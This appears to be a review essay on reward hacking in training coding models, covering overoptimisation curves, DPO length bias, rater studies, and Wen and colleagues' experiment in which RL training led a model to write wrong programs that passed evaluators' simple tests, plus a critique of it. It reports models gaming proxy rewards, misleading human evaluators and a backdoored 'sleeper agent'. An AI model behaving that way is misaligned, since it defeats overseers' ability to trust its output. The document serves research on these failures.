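As the number of samples grows, selection at first mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones, then mostly replaces good answers with the bad one. From 19 samples onwards, average quality is lower than with no selection. Score and quality have a correlation of 0.88 across the starting model's answers, so an ordinary check of the reward model would look reassuring. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the outcome depends mainly on a reward model's accuracy among the best answers, and much less on its average accuracy.

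Rising and then falling is one of several patterns true reward can follow as selection tightens. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, true reward changes direction at most once. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists the patterns this allows: steady improvement, immediate decline, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise. It also points out that adding a constant to every score makes the scores wrong but doesn't change which answer is selected.

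### Scores that can't backfire are rare

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for scores that a developer could safely optimise. They call a score hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. If no such pair exists, raising the average score can never lower the average true reward.

Whether an incomplete score ranks worse programs above better ones can depend on how many requirements it leaves out. To adapt their example of a robot that cleans three rooms, suppose a program should meet three requirements of equal value. If the score counts the first two, it never ranks a worse policy above a better one, as long as each policy always writes the same program. If it counts only the first, it ranks a program that meets that requirement alone above a program that meets the other two.

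But language models choose among answers at random, which makes the two-requirement score hackable too. A model that meets only the first requirement, and does so half the time, averages 0.5 on both the score and the true reward. A model that always meets just the third requirement averages 0 on the score and 1 on the true reward, so the two measures rank these models in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove that, once policies can vary their probabilities freely, the only unhackable scores are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that are the same for every policy. This still holds when considering only policies that come close to the highest possible score. But for any finite list of distinct policies, some useful score is unhackable without matching the true reward exactly.

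The result covers test-based rewards as much as learned ones, since a finite set of tests also ranks some pairs of policies wrongly. This breadth makes it less informative about practice, because a misranked pair makes a score hackable even if the two policies' true rewards barely differ or training would never reach either policy. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable score may never lead to hacking. They advise using learned rewards to produce a policy, then validating that policy separately before deployment.

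### The measured curves

Experiments are therefore needed to find how far training can go before quality drops. Later work cites the curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), who worked at OpenAI. To avoid the cost of human labels, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general written instructions. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

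In both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants that differ between methods and proxies, and this β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. The first term gives a gain proportional to the square root of KL, as in the linear model, and the second bends the curve downwards. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the reinforcement learning curve at d = exp(α/β − 1).

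With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n gain would peak at 4 nats, or about 150 samples, and return to zero at 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. So best-of-n at ordinary sample sizes may show little of the decline. Gao and colleagues devised the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

They interpret the constants through Manheim and Garrabrant's categories. When the noise is independent and normally distributed, a fixed share of each gain in proxy score comes from quality and the rest from luck, so such noise can lower α but can't make the gold score fall. They attribute most of the fall, and so most of β, to extremal Goodhart, in which the policy moves away from the kind of answers the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers in the training data are always better, the proxy may learn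 that longer is better without limit. They had seen optimised policies give very long answers where a short one would have been preferable. For causal Goodhart, they suggest that length and quality might both result from having more to say.

Larger proxies and more comparisons improved the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

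A KL penalty did not improve the gold score reached at a given KL distance. It only stopped the policy sooner, as ending training early would have, though Gao and colleagues suspect this finding depends on their settings. KL distance is also not a fair way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n for the same effect. When gold scores were plotted against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

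These experiments measure the damage done when a proxy fails to copy its teacher, but they leave out the teacher's own mistakes. Gao and colleagues name this omission as their main limitation and give the example of labellers who choose answers that only appear to match what they want. Lang and colleagues analyse this error. The policies were also GPT-3 models, which Gao and colleagues thought too weak for adversarial Goodhart, and they warned that their curves might not hold for more capable systems.

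### DPO and the pull of length

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether over-optimisation still occurs with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use the same preference pairs with different loss functions. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven strengths of KL constraint, and measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

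Quality again rose and then fell as models moved further from their starting point. With loose constraints, models often peaked a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted them about equally well.

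Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to answers that appear in no preference pair. Suppose the data contain two conflicting judgments, one preferring answer A to answer B and the other B to A, and the starting model gives both answers equally often. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained model also gives them equally often. It can do this by giving each half of the time, or by giving both equally rarely and nearly always producing a third answer that nobody has judged. In a small artificial task, all three methods moved probability onto sequences outside the data.

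Rafailov and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in DPO's implied reward could be explained by answer length alone. Length explained more for smaller models, and more under tight KL constraints at every model size. They suggest that a model with limited capacity or a tight KL constraint learns the simplest feature in the data first. If so, a strong KL penalty may limit how far a policy drifts while concentrating the drift on length. Correcting for length in training didn't prevent overoptimisation, so length wasn't the only feature involved. The experiments used summaries, so they don't show whether the same thing happens with code, where length can mean comments, error handling or repetition.

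### How much data supports how much optimisation

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but reported no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K the KL budget, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The rule comes from a simplified model in which every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed gold reward and a fraction p of the answers are relevant to each prompt. In this model, no policy can gain more than √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))) standard deviations of gold reward.

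The K part is the square-root relationship from the linear example, with a perfect scorer in place of the flawed one. The other part comes from counting the answers in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt, and the data contain no information about any others. A policy can at best pick the best of those 2pM. The largest of N normal draws lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean, and here N is about 2pM.

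Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow like log(pM). A smaller budget leaves information in the data unused, and a larger one risks optimising the proxy's errors. If pM were 1,000, the budget would be about 6.9 nats, and doubling the data would add only 0.7. The rule is less precise than these figures suggest, because nobody knows p for a real dataset and the guaranteed gain depends on log(p√(2M)), which can be much smaller than log(pM). The rule describes how the stopping point should move as data accumulate, but it doesn't give the stopping point for a particular run.

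The theorem doesn't predict a fall in gold reward either. In the proof, the proxy scores each answer at its expected gold reward given the data. Optimising such a proxy never lowers the gold reward on average, and the gain stops growing once the data run out. The gold reward falls only if the proxy is systematically wrong about some answers, as in the three-answer example.

To test the rule, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its comparisons, using from 600 to 300,000 of them. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena users, and about a third involved coding. For each of 128 further prompts, they generated 8,192 answers, applied best-of-n at many values of n, and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy reached. They also reweighted the same answers to imitate KL-penalised reinforcement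 learning without training a policy.

The square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gains when the labels had no noise. When random noise reversed a third of the labels, it explained about 95% to 96% for the two smaller proxies. M and its square root fitted far worse. Plain log M was harder to rule out because, for the smallest proxy, it fitted about as well, and slightly better with noisy labels. The larger datasets also covered more prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the gains could come from the extra comparisons, the extra variety or both. Either way, returns diminish quickly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

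Aouad and colleagues found each peak by using the gold model at every value of n. A developer who has only the proxy sees its score keep rising past the peak, and needs another measure of quality to know when to stop. For code, that measure could be a set of tests kept out of training. None of these three studies ran any code. Two used a larger reward model as the standard, and the third used GPT-4's preferences. If the larger model also rewards comments too much, its score could keep rising while the programs pass fewer tests.

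## Studies of raters: what people prefer when they compare code

A rater who picks the commented version of a program may simply like comments, or may wrongly believe that the program works. Only the mistaken belief supports the claim that raters misjudge code. Researchers can study taste by comparing two programs that behave identically, because a rater who prefers one can't be wrong about which works. To detect errors, they need programs that they know to be faulty, and to show that appearance caused the errors, they also need plainer versions of the same faulty programs.

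### Choosing between programs that both work

Figl, Kirchner and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow*, tested whether comments raise ratings. They showed 91 people an imitation of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, with three Python questions and three answers to each. All the answers to a question gave the same or very similar results. The researchers rotated the comments among the answers, so that different people saw the same program with no comments, with short comments at the ends of lines (inline), or with full lines of comment above the code (block). Participants rated how helpful each answer was on a seven-point scale.

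| Comments in the code | Average rating by novices | Average rating by experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.07 | 4.39 |
| Inline | 4.70 | 5.10 |
| Block | 5.60 | 5.48 |

Because the same programs appeared in all three forms, the comments must have raised the ratings. Both experts and novices responded to them, although the study counted anyone with at least two years of programming experience as an expert. Figl and colleagues did not test whether the comments helped anyone understand the code or notice a fault. Some of the block comments read like a lesson, such as one in a guessing game explaining that the program needs the `random` module to pick the winning number. This might help someone who came to the site with that question, but a programmer maintaining the game might delete it.

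Experienced programmers choosing code for their own work agree much less about comments. For *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,944 pairs of Python programs, each pair solving one problem in two ways. The two versions differed in commenting (765 pairs), computational complexity (1,030), readability (442) or modularity (706), meaning how far the code is divided into separate functions. The researchers hired 73 experts with computer science degrees and software engineering backgrounds, and asked which version they would choose in their daily work. Three experts rated each pair on a scale from 0, a strong preference for one version, to 5, a strong preference for the other, with no neutral option.

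For the commenting pairs, the researchers took sparsely commented programs from public datasets and had a language model, CodeGemma-7B, write heavily commented versions. One pair was a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, and the longer version had a comment on every branch. One expert rated the pair 5, strongly preferring the longer version, while the other two rated the pair 1 because they preferred the shorter version.

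Experts disagreed about commenting more than about anything else. Two experts' scores for the same commenting pair differed by 1.93 on average, compared with 1.81 for modularity, 1.67 for complexity and 1.49 for readability. People picking at random from the six scores would differ by 1.94 on average, but the experts weren't necessarily choosing at random. The gap would also be large if some experts always wanted comments and others never did.

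The experts' scores on commenting pairs were too far apart for them to have always preferred the same version. With three scores, the average gap is always two-thirds of the distance between the highest and the lowest, so the highest and lowest scores on these pairs were 2.9 points apart on average. Experts who prefer the same version can be at most 2 points apart, so on at least 29% of the commenting pairs, one expert must have chosen the heavily commented version and another the sparse one. The real share is probably much higher, because the minimum assumes that every such split was between a 0 and a 5. These figures don't show which version more of the experts preferred. Across all four kinds of pair, the experts used the whole scale more evenly than most of the language models that Mokhova and colleagues tested, which tended to choose the extremes.

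This experiment can't show that anyone misjudged a program. The experts were asked which version they would use, not to look for faults. The versions were labelled as having minimal or extensive comments, and the researchers intended both to work. They ran the generated programs and compared the output with that of the originals. About 14% differed, which the researchers, after inspecting them, attributed to random test values and minor formatting. This check doesn't catch a fault that was already in the original. The sparse Fibonacci function, for example, crashes when given 0 because it screens out only negative numbers, so it calls itself with −1 and −2 and then tries to add two empty results.

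The two studies are compatible because commented answers can get higher ratings on average even if many people prefer fewer comments. The settings also differ, since people who visit a question-and-answer site want an explanation, while people choosing code for a project may already know what it does. In a separate survey by Mokhova and colleagues, 25 developers said that company and project requirements influence how heavily they comment.

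Training can turn a modest difference in taste into a nearly uniform style, because it can magnify small differences in scores. If 60% of raters prefer the commented version of a working program and the starting model comments half of its programs, the ideal policy with a KL coefficient of 0.1 would comment 98% of them. Almost every user would get a style that 40% of the raters liked less, even though no rater had made a mistake and the programs worked as well as before. Heavy commenting by a trained model is therefore not evidence that its raters misjudged code.

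### Votes cast after running the program

Raters who can't tell whether a program works by reading its code may be able to tell by running it. *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website, built on Chatbot Arena, that lets them do so. A visitor enters a request, two anonymous models each write a program, and the site runs both before showing either answer, so that speed doesn't influence the vote. The visitor can try out the web page or game, edit the code, and then vote for one answer, a tie or "both bad". In five months the site collected more than 14,000 conversations involving ten models. The researchers kept 4,731 votes, from conversations with at least two exchanges in which the code had been run.

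To check these votes, two experts with more than five years of programming experience ran the programs from 470 of the conversations and voted again without seeing the original result. They agreed with the visitors' votes 80% and 86% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (83%). Zhuo and colleagues say many of the disagreements arose where both programs ran but handled inputs or errors differently. The experts had ten minutes for each vote, so they could have missed some of the same hidden faults as the visitors.

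The researchers turned the votes into a benchmark, BigCodeReward, which measures how well automatic judges predict those votes. Fifteen language models judged each pair twice, once from the code alone and once with the results of running it, which could include text output, error messages and screenshots. The judges could choose either answer or a tie, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

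| Judge | Accuracy from code alone | Accuracy with execution results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.9% | 62.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.2% | 61.1% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

Thirteen of the 15 judges were more accurate when given execution results, by 1.7 to 9.2 percentage points. Their accuracy rose by an average of 14 points on diagrams, which are hard to picture from source code, but by only 3 points on web pages. The other two, both InternVL3 models, became less accurate. Zhuo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that these judges handle mixed text and images unreliably.

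The improvement suggests that code alone often doesn't contain enough usable information to predict what people will think of the running program. People who vote without running the code also don't know how it behaves unless they can work that out by reading it, so their votes probably depend more on how the code and its explanation look. However, this applies a result about language models to people. No group voted on the same pairs without running them, so the data don't show how many votes would have changed, or whether the changes would have favoured longer or more heavily commented programs.

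The comparison between judges has two weaknesses. Only the judges without execution results were told to concentrate on code quality, structure and theoretical correctness, so some of the improvement may come from the difference in instructions. Judges with execution results also saw more of what the voters had seen, which would help them predict a vote even if the voter was wrong.

A comparison of model rankings provides some indirect evidence about how running code affects people's preferences. Visitors to Chatbot Arena judge coding answers as static text, while BigCodeArena's voters judge running programs. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.68. BigCodeArena's ranking had a weaker correlation, 0.43, with that of BigCodeBench, which scores Python tasks by running the programs. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the weaker match to BigCodeBench's restriction to Python. The platforms also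 have different users and requests, and a correlation based on ten models or fewer is imprecise. Still, BigCodeArena's ranking was closer to the other ranking based on votes, so running the code may change individual votes without greatly changing which models people prefer overall.

The appearance of a program's output can also sway voters who run it. They may choose a colourful web page over a plain one that handles input better. In one recorded conversation, a user tested an event-planning app by creating an event, then called the interface boring and asked for more emojis and brighter colours. The request is reasonable, but a vote based on it is weak evidence of correctness. Users also spent little time testing, as 72% of the recorded sessions in which they interacted with a program's interface lasted 30 seconds or less. In that time they may notice that a page doesn't load, but could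 easily miss a fault like the dropped zeros in answer A.

### Measuring the effect of style on votes

Votes on a public site could reveal the effect of style if an analyst added a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ( s_A − s_B + γ(x_A − x_B) )

Here s_A and s_B are the overall strengths of the two models, and x_A and x_B are the numbers of comment lines in their answers. If γ is positive, voters favoured the more heavily commented answer more often than the models' strengths would predict. The same term could instead measure length or the number of headings. Zhuo and colleagues compare rankings after matching the two answers by language or execution environment, but their formula has no term for style. They have published the votes, so other researchers could fit one.

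A positive γ could still reflect taste, error or both. Voters might choose commented programs because they are easier to maintain, or because comments make faults harder to see. To separate the two, the analyst would also need to know which programs worked, and check whether voters chose a broken program over a working one more often when the broken one had more comments. Even then, the result might arise because models add more comments to harder tasks, where faults are also harder to spot. Adding or removing comments at random, as Figl and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

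### Wrong answers that programmers accepted

An early study of ChatGPT included answers that the researchers knew to be wrong. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) put 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They compared its answers with the accepted human answers and checked them against documentation and other sources. Of ChatGPT's answers, 52% contained incorrect information and 77% contained redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary material. ChatGPT's answers averaged 266 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and the human answers averaged 214.

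A reader glancing at the code would have missed most of its faults. Only 2% of the code errors were syntax errors, which a computer would normally reject at once. Wrong logic accounted for 48%, and wrong use of functions or libraries for 39%. The answers were also worded confidently, with phrases such as "this will certainly fix it", whereas human answers were more likely to warn about side effects.

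Kabir and colleagues then asked 12 programmers, 11 of them students, to compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones. The pairs came from eight of the questions, five of which ChatGPT had answered incorrectly. The researchers gave both answers the same formatting. Each participant had 20 minutes and covered about five questions on average. They could run the code or search the web, except for Stack Overflow. All of them ran code from at least one answer, but they still failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time.

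This is evidence of error as well as taste, but weaker evidence that polished writing caused the error. Seven participants said ChatGPT's logical, comprehensive and readable explanations had convinced them, but they said this afterwards, and people may not know why they missed something. The study also had no plainly written versions of the wrong answers, which participants might have accepted just as often. Six participants blamed their lack of expertise, although Kabir and colleagues found no significant relationship between familiarity with a topic and overlooking errors. With so few participants, they could easily have missed a real one.

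Participants usually preferred the human answer to ChatGPT's more polished one, choosing it 65% of the time. On five-point scales, they also rated human answers higher for correctness (4.41 against 3.21) and conciseness (4.16 against 3.69). When they chose ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time. This is weak evidence that wrong answers had a special appeal, because ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions, so choices unrelated to correctness would have given about 63%. The difference could be chance, since participants chose ChatGPT only about 20 times.

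The 52% error rate was measured on a model from 2023, so it is weak evidence of how often current assistants make errors. People may also now overlook errors at a different rate, because better models make fewer mistakes but the remaining ones could be harder to find.

Other research suggests that cues outside the code can influence programmers. Figl and colleagues cite a large experiment by van der Linden and colleagues (2020) in which details displayed alongside answers affected whether people chose secure or insecure code. In Figl and colleagues' own experiment, the scores shown next to answers had no significant effect on ratings. They suggest this was because participants had only three answers to read for each question and could judge the content directly. A rater with many long programs to compare may rely more on shortcuts.

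### Comments as part of quality

Developers have good reason to want comments, clear names and well-organised code, because someone will have to maintain it. *Comments on Comments* (2022) examined 700,000 remarks by code reviewers on 2,000 popular GitHub projects and found that reviewers frequently asked for clarification of a change to the code or its comments. Figl and colleagues also cite experiments in which more relevant comments reduced the time people took to solve programming problems. On this view, raters who check for comments, as the HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines instruct, are assessing part of the code's true quality. A reward model that learns from those ratings to favour comments has learned something the developer wanted.

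The experts hired by Mokhova and colleagues sometimes applied this standard even when the pairs differed in something else. One pair contrasted a slow algorithm with a faster one. One expert wrote that a known, working algorithm is fine to use anywhere as long as it has proper comments. Another preferred the faster version but wanted more comments.

This argument supports a preference for useful comments, not comments in general. Figl and colleagues cite a classification of faults in comments based partly on 899 examples from open-source Java projects. The most common faults were misdescribing the code and merely restating it. Radmanesh and Imani (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing*, used GPT-3.5 to identify changes that left comments inconsistent with the code. These changes were about 1.5 times as likely to introduce a bug as consistent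 ones. Misleading comments may cause some of these bugs, but a rushed programmer might also neglect to update a comment and separately introduce a bug.

Even a preference for useful comments becomes a problem if it outweighs correctness, and studies that compare only working programs can't measure how often that happens.

Brooks (1983) proposed a theory of how people read code that may explain how the same comment could help one reader and mislead another. As Figl and colleagues describe it, programmers first guess what a program does, then look for "beacons" that confirm the guess, such as comments and variable names. If they find none, they examine the code more closely. By this account, the misleading comment in answer A would act as a beacon, and a rater might never examine the faulty line below it.

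Researchers could test this by giving reviewers the same faulty program with and without comments and counting how many find the fault. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) summarises a related experiment by Spadini and colleagues, which studied remarks from earlier reviewers instead of comments in the code. It had 85 participants, 57 of them professionals, and those who saw existing remarks found certain types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. Text alongside a program can therefore change which faults people notice. But comments in the code could have the opposite effect, because they usually describe what the author meant the code to do, while reviewers' remarks often point to possible problems.

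## A training experiment with human evaluators, and the dispute over it

The studies in the previous section did not compare raters' judgements of a model's programs before and after training. If training pushes a model towards faults that raters miss, the same raters should misjudge its programs more often afterwards. In a 2025 paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, Wen and colleagues tested this on programming problems and on questions about long stories. They asked evaluators whether each program was correct, not whether they liked it, so a wrong verdict could not be put down to taste.

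### A reward made from two easy tests

The programming problems came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic exercises with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as truly correct if it passed every test for its problem. The researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,148 problems to imitate correct solutions. They then trained the resulting model by reinforcement learning on 2,165 problems.

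The researchers had too few human judgments of programs to fit a reward model, so they based a substitute on how evaluators behaved in a pilot study. Evaluators often checked a program by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average, and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. To imitate this, the researchers picked the two tests for each problem that the starting model's programs passed most often. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed both tests and 0 otherwise.

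Under this rule, a program that handles only the simplest inputs gets the same reward as one that passes all 34 tests. Once a model's programs reliably pass the two easy tests, fixing their remaining errors does not increase its reward in training.

Wen and colleagues later compared this reward with their evaluators' verdicts and found a correlation of 0.59. The correlation was 0.63 between different evaluators' verdicts, and 0.49 between the evaluators' verdicts and true correctness. The two easy tests therefore predicted an evaluator's verdict almost as well as another evaluator's verdict did, and better than true correctness did. The tests still differ from a human evaluator, who can read a program and reject it for a fault that no test has exposed.

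The programming experiment therefore tests a proxy that resembles a rater. It has no preference pairs and no learned reward model, so it can't show whether a reward model would have learned the evaluators' mistakes.

### How the evaluators' verdicts changed

The researchers hired 20 people, mostly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and gave each a trial run of ten programs. They dropped those who cheated, for example by submitting text that looked like ChatGPT's, and those who wrote careless tests. The ten who remained were all experienced in Python. They had ten minutes for each program, could run it on their own inputs, and didn't know whether it came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

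Evaluators gave their confidence that a program was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. Answering 0% or 100% paid $9 if the verdict was right and $1 if it was wrong. Answering 25% or 75% paid $4 or $2, and answering 50%, or "unsure", paid $2. An evaluator with no idea would therefore have earned an average of $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by choosing 25% or 75%, and $2 by choosing "unsure". Wen and colleagues designed the payments to discourage "unsure" and warn against reading the confidence levels as probabilities. Even so, most of the additional wrong programs that evaluators accepted after training got 75%, not 100%, so gambling on the largest bonus doesn't explain those approvals.

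The table gives the results for programming and for the story questions, where the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The story-question runs did use learned reward models. One imitated human judgments of such arguments, and the other learned from general votes on Chatbot Arena.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluation error, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
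|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Story questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

On programming, correctness barely rose, while approval rose by 14.3 points. Evaluation error, the share of all verdicts that were wrong, rose by 14.4 points. Since correctness hardly changed, these nearly equal increases imply that almost all the additional errors were wrong programs accepted as correct. If evaluators had also rejected more correct programs, error would have risen clearly more than approval.

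Before reinforcement learning, evaluators accepted 29.6% of wrong programs, even though they were paid to be right and could run the code. This is direct evidence that raters misjudge code. After reinforcement learning, the rate rose to 47.9%, which is evidence that optimisation can make these misjudgments more common. A change in the mix of problems can't explain the increase, because the rates cover only problems that the models from before and after training both got wrong.

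Carelessness doesn't explain the increase. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (an average of 558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. However, both averages are close to the 600-second limit, so some evaluators probably ran out of time. A longer limit might have reduced the errors on either model's programs.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the size of the increase suggests. Nine of the ten evaluators made more errors on the trained model's programs. A paired t-test, which compares each evaluator's two error rates, gave a p-value of 0.049, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05. A cruder test that counts only the direction of each change gives about 0.02. Neither test measures how much the outcome would vary if the researchers repeated the training. They compared one starting model with one trained model,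 and a second run might have produced a model that passed easy tests in a different way.

### Fewer functions and more branches

The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read than the starting model's. They had fewer helper functions (small named functions that split a program into parts) and higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a program that grows with each branch or loop. This differs from the usual account of flawed ratings, which predicts programs with plenty of comments, clear names and a tidy structure.

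The reward came from running the programs, so neither comments nor tangled code could raise it directly. Wen and colleagues suggest that the style still mattered to the evaluators. When evaluators couldn't follow a program's logic, they fell back on writing simple tests. The trained model's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas the starting model's typically failed the first. In the terms of the partial-observation theory, the evaluator's own tests were the log, and training made the log look better without making the programs more correct.

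One example in the paper shows how this can happen. The problem gives an array of 1s and −1s, followed by queries that each name a start and an end position. For each query, the program should answer 1 if rearranging the array could make the numbers in that range add up to zero, and 0 otherwise. A correct solution only needs to check that the range has an even length and that the array contains enough of each number to fill half the range.

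The starting model's program sorts the array and uses a short helper function, `check`, which looks only at the two ends of the range. Evaluators easily found the mistake in this function. The trained model's program has no helper function. It sorts the queries, keeps a running total of the array in its original order, and works through nested loops and conditions. It also updates a counter that it never uses. It passed 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's program, but it passed every test that its evaluators wrote.

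The paper prints both programs but not the evaluators' tests. With the array `[1, -1, 1, -1]` and each query run separately, the programs would give these answers:

| Positions in the query | Correct answer | Starting model's program | Trained model's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 to 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 to 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An evaluator who tried only the first three queries would reject the starting model's program and accept the trained model's. Trying the last two would reverse that judgment. For the query 1 to 2, the trained model's program adds the first three numbers instead of the first two, then subtracts the first, and gets the correct answer, zero, only by coincidence.

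The fault is obvious. The program outputs 0 for every query that reaches the end of the array, so it fails even on `[1, -1]` with a query covering both numbers. A sixth or seventh simple test might well have exposed it. The example therefore illustrates the danger of unreadable code and, equally, how little a few passed tests prove.

Another printed program is short and fairly easy to follow, so obscurity wasn't the only way to mislead an evaluator. In this problem, a magician hides a bone under the first of a row of cups, then swaps cups on a table with holes in it. If the bone is over a hole, it falls through and stays there. The trained model's program follows the bone through the swaps but doesn't check for a hole until after the first swap. If there is a hole under the starting position and the first swap moves that cup, the program keeps tracking a bone that has already fallen. The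 program passed both tests an evaluator wrote. The starting model's program for the same problem could crash by reading past the end of a list, and evaluators spotted this at once.

Wen and colleagues noticed that evaluators often began by looking for code that crashed, and that the trained model produced less of it. Fewer crashes are an improvement, but they also removed a warning sign that the evaluators relied on.

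These examples were chosen to explain the effect and don't show that the trained model's programs were generally further from correct. The paper gives official pass rates for four pairs of wrong programs. The trained model's program passed fewer tests in two pairs and more in the other two.

### Training on every test instead

A control run helps to identify the cause. Wen and colleagues trained the model again with a reward for passing all the tests, and had people evaluate its answers to 160 of the original 250 problems. Correctness rose this time. Across the programming and story tasks, approval increased only slightly or fell, and false positives increased much less than under the flawed rewards. On programming, the evaluators also became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

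The control makes it harder to blame reinforcement learning in general, or a faulty implementation of it. After training on two easy tests, the model's programs did not fail more often than the starting model's, so this was at most a weak failure, in which correctness lags behind the score. They did fail more often than programs from a model trained on every test, but that comparison slightly favours the better reward because the researchers also used those tests to define correctness.

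They also tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had deliberately trained a "sleeper agent", a model that writes flawed code when a trigger appears in its prompt. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, identified that model's flawed programs with a score of 99.3%, where 50% is chance. A similar probe did little better than chance on the model trained with two easy tests. This model may have learned to write programs that pass simple tests without internally representing which ones were wrong, although the probe's failure doesn't prove that the information was absent.

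### The critique and its rerun

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll make the main challenge to these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in the blog track of ICLR 2026. They accept that optimising for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but they dispute the original paper's claim to have observed this under a standard training process, because they found what they regard as serious bugs in its code.

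Their strongest evidence concerns the story questions. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut each one to a few hundred before showing it to the model. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, it judged that about 87% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to choose the right answer. The reward models didn't see the story, so they couldn't check the answers. Under these conditions, training could teach the model little except how to sound convincing. In reruns of the original code, the trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

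They then repeated the training with the general reward model, with several changes. They gave both the model and the reward model the whole story, rewrote the reward model's instructions, replaced Llama-2-7B with the newer Llama-3.1-8B, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

This reversal is large, but it doesn't isolate the missing text as the cause. In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but shortened the stories again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy was gone, so the newer model or the new instructions must have been enough to remove it. This conflicts with their statement that the reward hacking was entirely due to the missing text, because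 restoring the text explains the large gain in accuracy but not the end of the decline.

The rerun also had no human evaluators. A model can become more accurate overall and still be more persuasive when it is wrong, so the false positive rate in the fixed version is unknown. Chandna and colleagues argue that a model would have to exploit the reward model before it could exploit people, which is also how the original paper explains the effect. That argument makes an effect on people less likely after the fixes, but the rerun didn't test for one.

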